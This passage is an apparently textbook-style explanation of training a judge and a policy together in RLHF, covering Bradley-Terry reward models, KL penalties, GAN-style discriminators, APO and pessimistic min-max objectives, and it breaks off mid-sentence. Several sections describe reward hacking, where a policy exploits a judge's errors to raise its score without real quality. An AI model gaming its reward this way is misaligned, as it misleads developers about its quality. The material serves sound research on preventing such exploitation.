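# Training a judge and a policy together: min-max and Stackelberg formulations

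## Reward models, policies and the games between them

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant by training it further on some measure of how good its answers are. A program can supply that measure for a sum or for code that comes with tests, but not for medical advice or a summary, so developers train a second model to score answers and then train the language model to score well. The language model in training is called the policy. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution over answers y to a prompt x. The scorer is called the judge. Some judges are reward models, which give each answer a single number; others are language models that read an answer and return a verdict.

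Every judge makes errors, and a policy trained hard enough for a high score ends up producing the answers that the judge overrates. One remedy is to keep training the judge while the policy trains. Each model then changes the other's training problem, a situation that game theory studies. Researchers have formalized this game in several conflicting ways. It is also unclear in general whether such a game has an equilibrium, whether training reaches it, and whether the judge is accurate there.

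### From comparisons to a trained policy

People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, so the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real example from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of many models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. The label records only which answer won, not whether it won for being correct or for being longer and more careful in tone. A reward model fitted to thousands of such labels can learn either pattern.

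To fit the reward model, developers need a rule that links scores to choices. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking by paired comparison. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. With y_w for the answer that won and y_l for the one that lost, this amounts to minimizing the average of

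−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

the Bradley-Terry loss. A pair that the reward model ranks correctly by two points adds 0.13 to the sum, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by two points adds 2.13. The reward model itself is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer removed and a layer that produces one number put in its place.

This model has two limits that matter later. Only differences between scores enter the loss, so adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change it. Liu and colleagues stress that comparisons can determine how much better one answer is than another, but not how good either is. The model also places all answers to a prompt on one scale, so it cannot represent a population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

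With the reward model in hand, developers train the policy π to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)).

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The other is the KL penalty, which lowers the objective as the policy moves away from a fixed reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy favors answers that the reference policy would seldom give. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

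This problem has an exact solution:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

For each answer, π\* multiplies the probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of π\*, the objective for each prompt is β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique maximizer.

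Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since the sum runs over every possible text. Developers therefore approach the optimum step by step with reinforcement learning. They sample answers, score them, and raise the probability of those that score above average. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for r and trained the policy on the comparisons, with no separate reward model.

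Small errors in a judge matter so much because the exponential amplifies them. Suppose the reference policy writes a plain answer 90% of the time and a flashy one 10% of the time, people find the two equally good, and the reward model overrates the flashy one by two points. At β = 1, the optimal policy writes flashy answers 45% of the time. With the same two-point error, the share rises to 86% at β = 1/2 and 99.7% at β = 1/4.

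### Why a frozen judge gets exploited

Reward hacking means raising the judge's score without raising the quality that the judge was meant to measure. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes how this happens. Early in training, a high score and real quality go together, but strong optimization shifts the policy's probability toward answers that were rare in the judge's training data. For those answers, surface features such as length or an authoritative tone can dominate the score.

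Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the effect carefully. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons labeled by the large model, then optimized policies against the proxies while tracking the large model's score. That score rose and later fell, even as the proxy's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score fitted the curve d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b depend on the proxy. More comparisons and larger proxies improved the result. In their runs, a KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the large model's score at any given distance from the starting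 policy, though they warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

The same curve appears in current practice, with much stronger models and a different kind of judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on medical questions, using a language model as the judge to check each answer against a written list of criteria. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one graded the policy on a separate medical benchmark. The training judge's score climbed to 72%. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, so the remaining 360 steps of apparent progress made the policy worse. Late in the run, about 40% of all criteria were marked as met by the training judge but not by the stronger one. The stronger judge is also imperfect, but a constant bias would only shift its curve up or down, not make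 it fall while the other rose. Yang and colleagues concede that a bias that changes along with the policy could do so, but their inspection of the answers pointed to template-like shortcuts instead.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines the extent to which more data can solve the problem. In its model, the gain in true quality is at most proportional to the square root of the smaller of two quantities: the divergence K allowed to the policy and the logarithm of the number of comparisons M. This law closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. It implies that K should grow like log M, since a larger K risks optimizing the judge's errors and a smaller one wastes data. Taken literally, it also implies that doubling the gain the data can support requires raising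 the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The theorem covers pairs chosen in advance, without knowledge of which answers are good, so it does not settle how much a developer gains by choosing new pairs as the policy changes.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, identify a problem that even unlimited data from the starting policy would not fix. Developers fit the reward model to answers from that policy, then use it to score answers from the policy as it changes during training. With unlimited data, this would do no harm if the reward model could represent human judgment exactly. It generally cannot, so its best fit depends on which answers it was fitted to, just as the straight line that best fits one part of a curve is wrong for another part. Their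 argument gives the strongest reason to retrain, which is that the right reward model for the current policy differs from the right one for the starting policy.

A value judge assesses whether people would approve of an answer after informed reflection, and there is no answer key for that question. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models any judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, where true quality is unobservable. The experiments above use a larger model as ground truth, but no larger model can serve as ground truth on a question of values.

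### How retraining makes a game

To keep the judge accurate as the policy changes, a developer can collect new human comparisons on the policy's latest answers, but this is slow and expensive. Ackermann and colleagues propose a cheaper method that needs no new labels. It reuses the old comparisons but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. The weight is the probability of the pair under the current policy divided by its probability under the starting policy. With either method, the judge depends on the policy, which already depends on the judge because it trains on the judge's scores.

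Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, write this loop as two linked objectives. The policy's parameters θ are chosen to maximize the KL-penalized score J(θ, φ), which depends on the judge's parameters φ. The judge's parameters are chosen to minimize a prediction error L(θ, φ), which depends on θ because the policy generates the data, so neither objective can be optimized in isolation. Retraining does not guarantee improvement. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and a judge that adapt to each other may settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

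In game theory, a player is anything that selects among options and has a payoff that depends on every player's selection. It doesn't need to have intentions. Here an optimization algorithm does the selecting, and "the policy chooses x" is shorthand for "training moves the policy's parameters to x".

A player's best response is the option that gives it the highest payoff when the other player's choice is fixed. The closed-form optimum π\* is the policy's best response to a frozen reward model. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing only its own choice.

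In a zero-sum game the two players' payoffs always add up to zero, so a single quantity describes the whole game. Finding good play becomes a min-max problem, in which one player minimizes that quantity and the other maximizes it. The order of the minimization and maximization can matter. Suppose a judge can check an answer for only one of two flaws, and every answer the policy can write has exactly one of them. The policy scores 1 if its flaw escapes the check and 0 otherwise. It scores 1 if the judge has to commit first, because it can then pick the other flaw, but 0 if it has to commit first itself, because the judge can then check for the flaw it chose. The order stops mattering if the players can randomize. A judge that checks for each flaw half the time holds the policy to an average of 1/2, and a policy that uses each flaw half the time guarantees itself that average, whoever moves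 first. A pair of choices at which the order makes no difference is called a saddle point, which in a zero-sum game is the same as a Nash equilibrium.

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits first and a follower responds after seeing the commitment. The Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when the leader makes the best commitment, foreseeing the follower's best response. If the follower has several equally good responses, the definition needs a rule for choosing among them, as the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit. Bilevel optimization expresses the same structure as an optimization problem. With the policy as leader, the problem is to maximize J(θ, φ\*(θ)) over θ, where φ\*(θ) is the φ that minimizes L(θ, φ). Because φ\* depends on θ, the policy accounts for how the judge will change in response, whereas in Nash play it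 treats the judge as given.

### A worked example

A small game shows how much that difference can matter. The policy writes either flashy or plain answers. The judge is either strict or trusting, and a strict judge marks down flashy answers. Each cell lists the policy's payoff first, then the judge's.

| | Judge strict | Judge trusting |
|---|---|---|
| Policy flashy | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Policy plain | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

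The judge's payoff is higher when it is strict with flashy answers or trusting with plain ones. The policy's payoff is its score, which is one point higher for flashy answers than for plain ones, whether the judge is strict or trusting.

Suppose the policy and the judge choose at the same time. Flashy answers are the policy's best response whatever the judge does, and the judge's best response to flashy answers is to be strict. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore flashy answers and a strict judge, which gives the policy a payoff of 2. Taking turns leads to the same equilibrium. Starting from plain answers and a trusting judge, the policy can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by switching to flashy answers. The judge then retrains and becomes strict, which lowers the policy's payoff to 2, and neither player can improve further by changing alone.

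If the policy commits first, flashy answers make the judge strict and give the policy 2, while plain answers make the judge trusting and give it 3. A policy that anticipates the judge's response therefore chooses plain answers. The judge loses nothing, since its payoff is 1 in both outcomes. In a zero-sum game, the policy could gain the extra point only if the judge lost one.

Commitment helps only the player whose choice changes the other's behavior. If the judge commits first, the policy writes flashy answers whether the judge is strict or trusting, so the judge does best to be strict and the outcome is the same as before. Letting the policy commit first doesn't guarantee that it behaves well either. A policy is a probability distribution, so it can commit to a mixture of plain and flashy answers. If slightly more than half are plain, trusting is still the judge's best response, but the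 policy gets a payoff of almost 3.5 and the judge is wrong nearly half the time. Foresight gives the leader a higher payoff, but whether users also get better answers depends on how the payoffs were set.

### Rival formulations

Researchers disagree about what the judge should optimize and whether the judge or the policy should move first. Some make the judge a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell the policy's answers from gold answers, which come from experts or a stronger model and which developers take as good. Adversarial preference optimization uses this approach, and Cai and colleagues class it as a game between a generator and an evaluator. Others train the policy against a worst-case judge, which is whichever reward model scores the policy lowest among the many that fit the same comparisons about equally well.

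When the players move in sequence, either can lead. If the policy leads, the judge retrains on its answers. Gauthier and colleagues model the game this way, and they use the term alignment collapse for what happens when the policy's training ignores this retraining. If the judge leads, the developer chooses a reward model by predicting the policy that optimizing it will produce. The remaining formulation freezes the judge and has two policies compete for its preference. The aim is a policy that no rival beats more than half the time.

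## Training the judge to tell the policy's answers from good ones

A discriminator can be retrained without new human comparisons, because the developer already knows which answers are gold and which came from the policy. The developer collects the gold answers once. After each round of training, the developer samples new answers from the policy to the same prompts. The judge trains to score gold answers above the policy's, and the policy trains to raise the score the judge gives its answers.

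A judge trained this way lowers its scores for features that the policy currently overuses. In the earlier example, the policy came to write flashy answers 86% of the time because a frozen reward model overrated them. If only 10% of the gold answers are flashy, flashiness is strong evidence that an answer came from the policy, so a retrained discriminator lowers its score for flashy answers and the policy no longer benefits from writing them. The retraining has to continue because, as Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) point out in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, a discriminator fitted only to the initial policy can keep rewarding features that no longer separate the policy's answers from the gold ones.

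The saving in labels depends on assuming that every gold answer is better than every policy answer to the same prompt. This is roughly true while the policy is weak, but less so as it improves. Once the policy writes as well as the gold source, about half the labels mark the worse answer as better.

### Adversarial networks and adversarial imitation

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the game as a way to generate data such as images. A generator G turns random noise z into an image, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. They compare the pair to counterfeiters and police, each of whom improves because the other does. The game is

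min over G, max over D: E_real[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator has a simple formula:

D\*(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_G(x)),

where the two p's are the probabilities of x under the real data and under the generator. With the numbers above, a flashy answer gets 0.10/(0.10 + 0.86), or about 0.10, and a plain one gets 0.90/(0.90 + 0.14), or about 0.87. Substituting D\* into the objective leaves −log 4 plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is zero only when they are equal. The generator's best choice is therefore to reproduce the data's distribution, and D\* is then 1/2 for every input. Such a discriminator is worthless as a judge. That does no harm in image generation, where developers keep the generator and throw the discriminator away.

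*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied the idea to behavior. The learner has recordings of an expert at work, cannot ask for more, and receives no reward. Supervised learning can train the learner to copy each recorded action, but small errors lead it into situations that the recordings do not cover, where it makes larger ones. Inverse reinforcement learning instead searches for a reward function under which the expert's behavior is the best available, then trains a policy on that function. This is slow because testing each candidate reward takes a whole run of reinforcement learning.

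Ho and Ermon proved that if the reward function can take any form, the two stages together yield a policy that takes each action in each situation exactly as often as the expert does. A discriminator can therefore push the policy toward the expert's behavior directly, and training alternates between updating the two models. They tried this on nine simulated control tasks. On most of the harder ones, the policy almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. With a simulated humanoid, it equaled the expert for every amount of data they tried, while supervised copying never passed 60%. Copying needed less data on one task, which involved a robot arm.

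The simplest way to apply this to language models is to treat the prompt as the situation and the whole answer as the action. Matching the expert then means giving each answer as often as the expert would.

### The APO game

Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, adapted the game to language models and tied the judge to human preferences. Their method, APO, starts from this problem:

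min over r, max over π: E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − E_{y∼gold}[r(x, y)],

subject to KL(P ‖ Q_r) < η₂ and KL(π ‖ π_ref) < η₁.

The objective is the average score of the policy's answers minus that of the gold answers. The policy π is trained to raise this difference and the judge r to lower it. The constraint with η₁ keeps the policy near the reference policy, as the KL penalty does in ordinary training.

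The constraint with η₂ applies to the judge. Ho and Ermon's discriminator had no such constraint. P is the probability that a person prefers one answer to another, and Q_r is the probability of that preference implied by the judge's scores under the Bradley-Terry model. The constraint lets the judge widen the gap between gold and policy answers only while it still predicts human choices well.

Cheng and colleagues changed two things to make this trainable. First, they replaced the raw difference in scores, which has no bound, with a logistic loss. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) trains on a similar contrast and also uses a logistic loss, because with the raw difference, continued training would push the scores of the model's own answers toward minus infinity. In APO, the logistic loss is the Bradley-Terry loss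 with the gold answer as the winner of each pair. This loss concentrates training on the pairs the judge gets wrong. If the gold answer trails by two points, the pair's gradient is 88% as large as it would be with the raw difference, compared with 12% if the gold answer leads by two points.

The other change turns the judge's constraint into a penalty. KL(P ‖ Q_r) is the average of −log Q_r over human comparisons, minus the entropy of P, which does not depend on the judge. Making the divergence small is thus the same as making the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss small on human comparisons. The judge ends up minimizing

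−E[log σ(r(x, y_gold) − r(x, y_π))] − β₂ · E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))],

where y_π is an answer sampled from the policy and β₂ sets the weight of the human data. Gold answers cost more to collect than comparisons do, so developers have fewer of them, and Cheng and colleagues found that β₂ had to be large to stop the judge from overfitting to the gold answers.

The judge now minimizes the logistic loss while the policy maximizes an average score, so their payoffs no longer sum to zero. The game that APO trains therefore only approximates the min-max problem above.

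The judge and the policy train in alternating epochs (full passes through the data). While the judge trains, the policy stays fixed and supplies the samples that the judge learns to score below the gold answers. Then the judge stays fixed while the policy trains on the usual KL-penalized objective, which any standard method can optimize. Cheng and colleagues tried rejection sampling (drawing four answers and fine-tuning on the highest-scoring one), a ranking method called RRHF, and Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO). The procedure resembles Nash play, in which neither player is the leader.

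### Why a constant judge solves the unconstrained game

Without the preference constraint, the min-max problem is solved by any judge under whose score the gold answers are optimal, meaning that no policy within reach outscores them on average. This assumes that the gold answers' distribution is itself within reach, less than η₁ from the reference policy. The policy can then copy that distribution and bring the difference in average scores to zero, whatever the judge. The maximum over policies is therefore never below zero, and the best the judge can do is hold it at zero.

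Many judges meet that condition. One gives a high score to every answer the gold source might write and a low score to everything else. Another gives all answers to a prompt the same score. Under this constant judge, every policy ties with gold, so the value of the game is zero and the problem is solved even though the policy has learned nothing. In the 2014 game, the discriminator becomes constant only once the generator has matched the data. APO reverses the order of the two operations, putting the judge's choice on the outside, so the judge can be constant from the start.

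A flat judge is also hard to interpret in practice. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a discriminator and a reasoning policy together. A fall in the discriminator's accuracy toward 50%, the level of guessing, indicated success only if the policy also answered more held-out questions correctly. Otherwise, the learned score no longer tracked performance on the task.

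The preference constraint excludes the constant judge except where people are close to indifferent. Equal scores imply that people choose each answer half the time. If they prefer answer A to answer B 88% of the time, the divergence between the two predictions is 0.33, so any η₂ below 0.33 excludes the constant judge. In APO's training loss, a constant judge incurs 0.69 on every human comparison, and it can reduce this by ranking the answers as people do.

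The constraint can also move the target away from the gold answers if human comparisons disagree with them. Suppose the gold source writes A and B equally often, although people prefer A 88% of the time. With η₂ close to zero, the judge has to score A about two points above B, so a policy free to write only A beats the gold average by about one point. At η₂ = 0.07, the judge can reduce the gap to about one point and the policy's lead to about half a point, but the policy still does best by writing only A. The value of the game is above zero in both cases, because no admissible judge makes the gold mixture optimal.

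### The game as maximum likelihood

The discriminator has a second justification, from inverse reinforcement learning, which also explains what its scores mean. Drop the preference term again, and give the policy a KL penalty of strength β in place of the hard limit η₁. The policy's best response to a judge r is then the distribution from the previous section,

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

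Now choose the judge for which this best response would make the gold answers as probable as possible. The quantity to maximize is the average log-likelihood of the gold answers:

L(r) = E_gold[log π_r(y|x)] = E_gold[log π_ref(y|x)] + E_gold[r(x, y)]/β − E_x[log Z(x)].

The judge has no influence on the first term. The gradient of the second with respect to the judge's parameters is E_gold[∇r]/β. For the third, differentiating the logarithm of the sum Z(x) gives 1/β times a weighted average of ∇r, and the weights are the probabilities π_r(y|x). Putting the terms together,

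∇L = (1/β) · (E_gold[∇r(x, y)] − E_{π_r}[∇r(x, y)]).

The gradient is the expert average minus the policy average. It raises scores on gold answers and lowers them on the policy's own, just as a judge does when it tries to lower E_π[r] − E_gold[r]. If the policy has fully adapted to the current judge, learning to tell the two apart is the same as fitting a reward function to expert answers by maximum likelihood. In real training the policy has only partly adapted, so the judge follows this gradient approximately. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) gives this derivation as the basis of RARO, a method for training reasoning models. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that the likelihood problem is equivalent to a min-max problem. Multiplying the min-max objective by −β gives APO's objective with a KL penalty on the policy and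 no preference constraint.

A case with two answers, A and B, shows where the process stops. The reference policy produces each answer half the time, the gold source produces A 80% of the time, and β is 1. If the judge starts with equal scores, its gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on A's score and −0.3 on B's. The scores move apart until A's is higher by log 4, or about 1.39 points. The policy then also produces A 80% of the time, so the gradient is zero.

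This judge is not constant, although the game has no preference constraint. The KL penalty accounts for the difference. A hard limit costs the policy nothing until it reaches the limit, whereas a penalty charges for every step away from the reference policy. Under a constant judge, the penalized policy would slide back to writing A half the time. To hold it at 80%, the judge must keep scoring A higher. In general, the score at the solution is

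r(x, y) = β · log(gold(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

plus any amount that is the same for all answers to a prompt. So the score measures how much more often the gold source writes an answer than the reference policy does. An answer that both give equally often scores zero, however good it is.

Supervised fine-tuning also maximizes the likelihood of the gold answers, and it needs no judge. If the judge can represent any score, the two methods have the same optimum. They differ when scores are bounded. Li and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, a reference policy that gives them equal probability, and a single demonstration. Supervised training moves all the probability to the demonstrated answer. If scores can only range from 0 to R, the adversarial method gives that answer a probability of e^(R/β)/(2 + e^(R/β)), which is 79% when R/β is 2. The other two answers share the remaining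 21%, and they may be reasonable even though nobody demonstrated them.

Adversarial training is also more practical for models that reason before answering, because its gradient requires only sampled answers and their scores. Computing the likelihood of an answer would require summing over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, which is infeasible.

Li and colleagues also tested whether models can learn about quality from the contrast. They trained models on only the preferred answers from a dataset of human comparisons. On held-out pairs, the models trained with a learned reward gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, while the supervised model gave the rejected answer the higher probability. The effect on general ability was small, with the average score on a set of standard benchmarks rising from 59.47% to 61.03%.

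### APO's experiments

Cheng and colleagues ran their tests in 2023 on models with 7 billion parameters, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but the ablations are still relevant to the theory. They used a public dataset in which people compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, with 20,000 prompts for training judges and 66,000 for training policies. They could not afford to have people write gold answers to the 20,000 prompts, so they asked GPT-4 for them. About 5,000 requests failed because the conversations violated OpenAI's content rules, and for these they substituted a random one of a few prewritten refusals. For another 1,700 prompts without a reply, they used the better of the dataset's answers.

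They measured a judge's accuracy as the share of held-out human comparisons in which it scored the preferred answer higher. They also measured its calibration error, the average gap between the probability it assigns to an answer being preferred and how often people prefer it. A calibration error of 0.03 means the probabilities are off by about three percentage points on average.

| Judge | Accuracy | Calibration error |
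|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons only | 63.04% | 0.019 |
| APO, first epoch | 66.73% | 0.033 |
| APO, second epoch | 67.07% | 0.025 |
| APO, third epoch | 67.56% | 0.031 |
| First epoch, no preference term | 56.58% | 0.167 |
| First epoch, raw score difference | 63.94% | 0.067 |
| Extra training without gold-policy pairs | 63.53% | 0.041 |
| Updated in sequence, first epoch | 64.17% | 0.057 |
| Updated in sequence, second epoch | 63.61% | 0.087 |
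| Updated in sequence, third epoch | 64.23% | 0.093 |

APO's judges agreed with people more often than the baseline judge did, though their probabilities were less reliable. Most of the gain in accuracy, 3.7 of 4.5 points, came in the first epoch, when the only policy answers used to train the judge were the original policy's, so adaptation to a changing policy cannot explain that part. The more likely cause is that APO's judges were also trained on GPT-4's answers, which the baseline judge was not. The test is also a poor measure of adaptation in later epochs, because its held-out comparisons are between older answers from other models. A judge could become much better at scoring the current policy's answers without any change in its accuracy on the test.

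The most informative run left out the preference term. Its judge, trained only to tell GPT-4's answers from the policy's, agreed with people 56.58% of the time, not far above chance, and Cheng and colleagues considered it too poor to train a policy. The judge made confident predictions, so a constant judge cannot explain the result, and its calibration error was about nine times the baseline's. It had evidently learned to recognize the source of an answer, which is a weak guide to which of two other answers people prefer. The canned refusals must have made the source even easier to recognize, since about a quarter of the gold answers came from a handful of fixed texts.

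In the normal procedure, Cheng and colleagues retrained the judge from the same pretrained model in every epoch. The sequential variant continued from the previous epoch's judge, and the judge's calibration error grew each time. The policy trained with this judge had the highest average score of all in the second epoch, but in the third the judge failed to improve the policy. This result fits the theory poorly, because the variant that failed is closer to gradient descent ascent, in which each player continues from where it last stopped.

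The policies improved with all three training methods. With DPO on the stronger base model, GPT-4 preferred the trained policy to the original on 74.2% of prompts when training used an APO judge, compared with 68.9% when it used the baseline judge. GPT-4 had also written the gold answers, so it may have favored policies whose answers resembled its own, though people who compared answers to 100 prompts tended to have the same preference. Only rejection sampling, the weakest of the three methods, ran for all three epochs, and APO's lead over the baseline grew with each epoch.

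Wiliński and colleagues later applied the approach to newer models. Their discriminator sees only eight features of an answer, such as its length, its topics, and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness, so a developer can see what it rewards. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 4,000 answers from GPT-5.1, written for either adults or children. A judge model preferred the answers it gave after supervised training to the original model's in 79.0% of comparisons, excluding ties. Further training against the discriminator, which they refitted along the way, raised this to 85.8%. Training directly on the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings lowered it to 73.8%, which suggests that GPT-5.1's answers contained information about how to weigh the features.

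In a separate test, Wiliński and colleagues used discriminators of the same kind to choose among answers from a single model. The discriminators scored a random demonstration above a random model answer 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But the answer they ranked highest out of 16 beat a random alternative in only 58.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. Wiliński and colleagues suspect that the 16 candidates were too similar for selection to help much. The gap also fits APO's ablation result, since ranking answers from one source is a different task from telling two sources apart.

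### Whether the gold answers set a ceiling

The best policy against a discriminator is a copy of the gold source. Chen and colleagues prove that their version of the game reaches its optimum only when the policy's distribution equals that of the human data, and they acknowledge that a fixed target limits how good the model can become. If the policy finds a better proof than any in the gold set, a perfect discriminator gives it a lower score because the gold source would not have written it. The likelihood reading has the same problem. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe the expert's answer as a choice from a menu of possible answers, and they acknowledge the limitation that their model assumes complete information about the menu. In effect, an answer that never occurred to the expert counts as one that the expert rejected.

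One reply is that most policies are still well below the ceiling. When Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov trained a 7-billion-parameter model on expert poems, GPT-5 chose the model's poems over the experts' only 25% of the time. But this reply gets weaker as models improve, and it does not help a developer whose policy is already the strongest model available.

A better reply is that the ceiling comes from letting the judge be any function. Ho and Ermon contrast their method with apprenticeship learning, an older approach that allows only a restricted class of reward functions and looks for a policy that does better than the expert on all of them. If the true reward is in the class, such a policy really is better than the expert. No such policy exists if the class contains both a reward function and its exact opposite, because a policy that gains on one loses on the other and can at best match the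 expert on both. But if every function in the class rewards, say, making fewer errors, a policy that makes fewer errors than the expert scores higher on all of them.

APO's preference constraint can supply this sense of direction. A judge that has to agree with human comparisons cannot reverse its scores just because the policy's answers have become better than the gold answers. In the example with A and B, this constraint let the policy write the better answer more often than the gold source did. The policy can improve in this way only as far as the human comparisons remain a good guide to answers better than any that people have compared.

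APO's results are compatible with this reply but do not establish it. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned one of their base models directly on GPT-4's gold answers, and it averaged 2.18 when scored by a separate reward model trained on more human data. DPO with an APO judge reached 2.61, so pure imitation was not the best use of the gold answers. However, DPO with the baseline judge, which was not trained on gold answers, already reached 2.35, while RRHF with an APO judge reached only 1.99, so the choice of training method mattered at least as much as the game. The scoring model was also trained on comparisons from the same dataset as the judges, which favors policies trained on those judges over a policy trained to imitate. Cheng and colleagues also report no score for GPT-4's own answers, so their results cannot show whether any policy surpassed them.

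## Training the policy against the worst judge the data allow

In the pessimistic formulation, the human comparisons are fixed, and the question is how far a judge fitted to them can be trusted. Many reward models fit the same comparisons almost equally well. They give similar scores to the kinds of answers that people compared often, but their scores for other kinds differ, sometimes widely. Ordinary training uses one of these models, and the policy learns to exploit that model's errors.

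Pessimism trains the policy to maximize its score under whichever plausible reward model scores it lowest, so the policy does well only if all of them rate it highly. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this suits fixed data. A learner that can collect new data usually does the opposite and inflates uncertain estimates, because trying an uncertain option shows how good it is. With fixed data, nothing corrects an overestimate, so optimism leads to confident choices that the data barely support.

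### The pessimistic objective

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give each policy the value

T(π) = min over r: η · (E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − E_{y∼base}[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)) + L(r),

and choose the policy that maximizes T. L(r) is the average Bradley-Terry loss on the human comparisons. The objective subtracts the average score of a baseline policy because comparisons determine only differences between scores. The adversary, which picks r, can lower the policy's advantage over the baseline, but it pays for this with a worse fit to the data. A larger η makes it accept more misfit.

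Suppose the policy can write answer A or B, and the baseline always writes a third answer, C. People preferred A to C in 80 of 100 comparisons and B to C in 9 of 10. With C's score set to zero, the best-fitting reward model gives A a score of log 4, or 1.39, and B log 9, or 2.20. Without a KL penalty, ordinary training therefore produces a policy that writes only B.

We now add the adversary, with η = 1/22 and still no KL penalty. Setting the derivative to zero shows that its best move is to fit the data as if five of the policy's wins (η times the 110 comparisons) were losses. If the policy always writes A, this leaves 75 wins in 100 and lowers A's score to 1.10; if it always writes B, this leaves 4 wins in 10 and lowers B's score to −0.41. With the adversary's penalty for misfit included, always writing A is worth 1.24 points and always writing B only 0.70, so A is now the better choice.

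Mixing A and B does better still. If the policy writes B with probability p, the adversary reverses 5p of B's wins and 5(1 − p) of A's. The best p is 27%, which makes the two resulting scores equal at 1.17. The policy still writes B sometimes because the adversary gains little by misjudging an answer that the policy seldom writes.

### Swapping max and min

In this objective the policy commits first, so evaluating each candidate policy means fitting a new reward model. The reverse order is much easier, because the policy's best response to a given judge has a closed form. Liu and colleagues prove that both orders give the same value if the set of reward models is compact and "convex-like". Compact roughly means that the set is bounded and contains its own limits. Convex-like means that, for any weighted average of two reward models in the set, the set contains a model that serves the adversary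 at least as well as that average against every policy.

A set that contains all weighted averages of its members meets the second condition, because the policy's advantage is linear in the scores and the Bradley-Terry loss is convex in them. Linear functions of fixed features form such a set, but neural networks of a fixed size generally do not, because a single network of that size usually cannot compute the average of two others' outputs. The reward models that developers train are neural networks, so for them the swap is an idealization.

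The two orders can also lead to different policies even when their values are equal. In the example without a KL penalty, the judge that solves the swapped problem scores A and B equally, at 1.17. Any mixture of the two is then a best response, including always writing B, which pessimism is meant to prevent. With a KL penalty, each judge has a unique best response, and Liu and colleagues prove that the best response to the judge that solves the swapped problem also solves the original problem. With β = 1/4 and a reference policy that writes A and B equally often, this policy writes B 33% of the time, compared with 96% for the best response to the best-fitting reward model.

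### The guarantee and its coverage assumption

Take any policy π that the developer would like to match. With high probability, the true average quality of π exceeds that of the learned policy by at most

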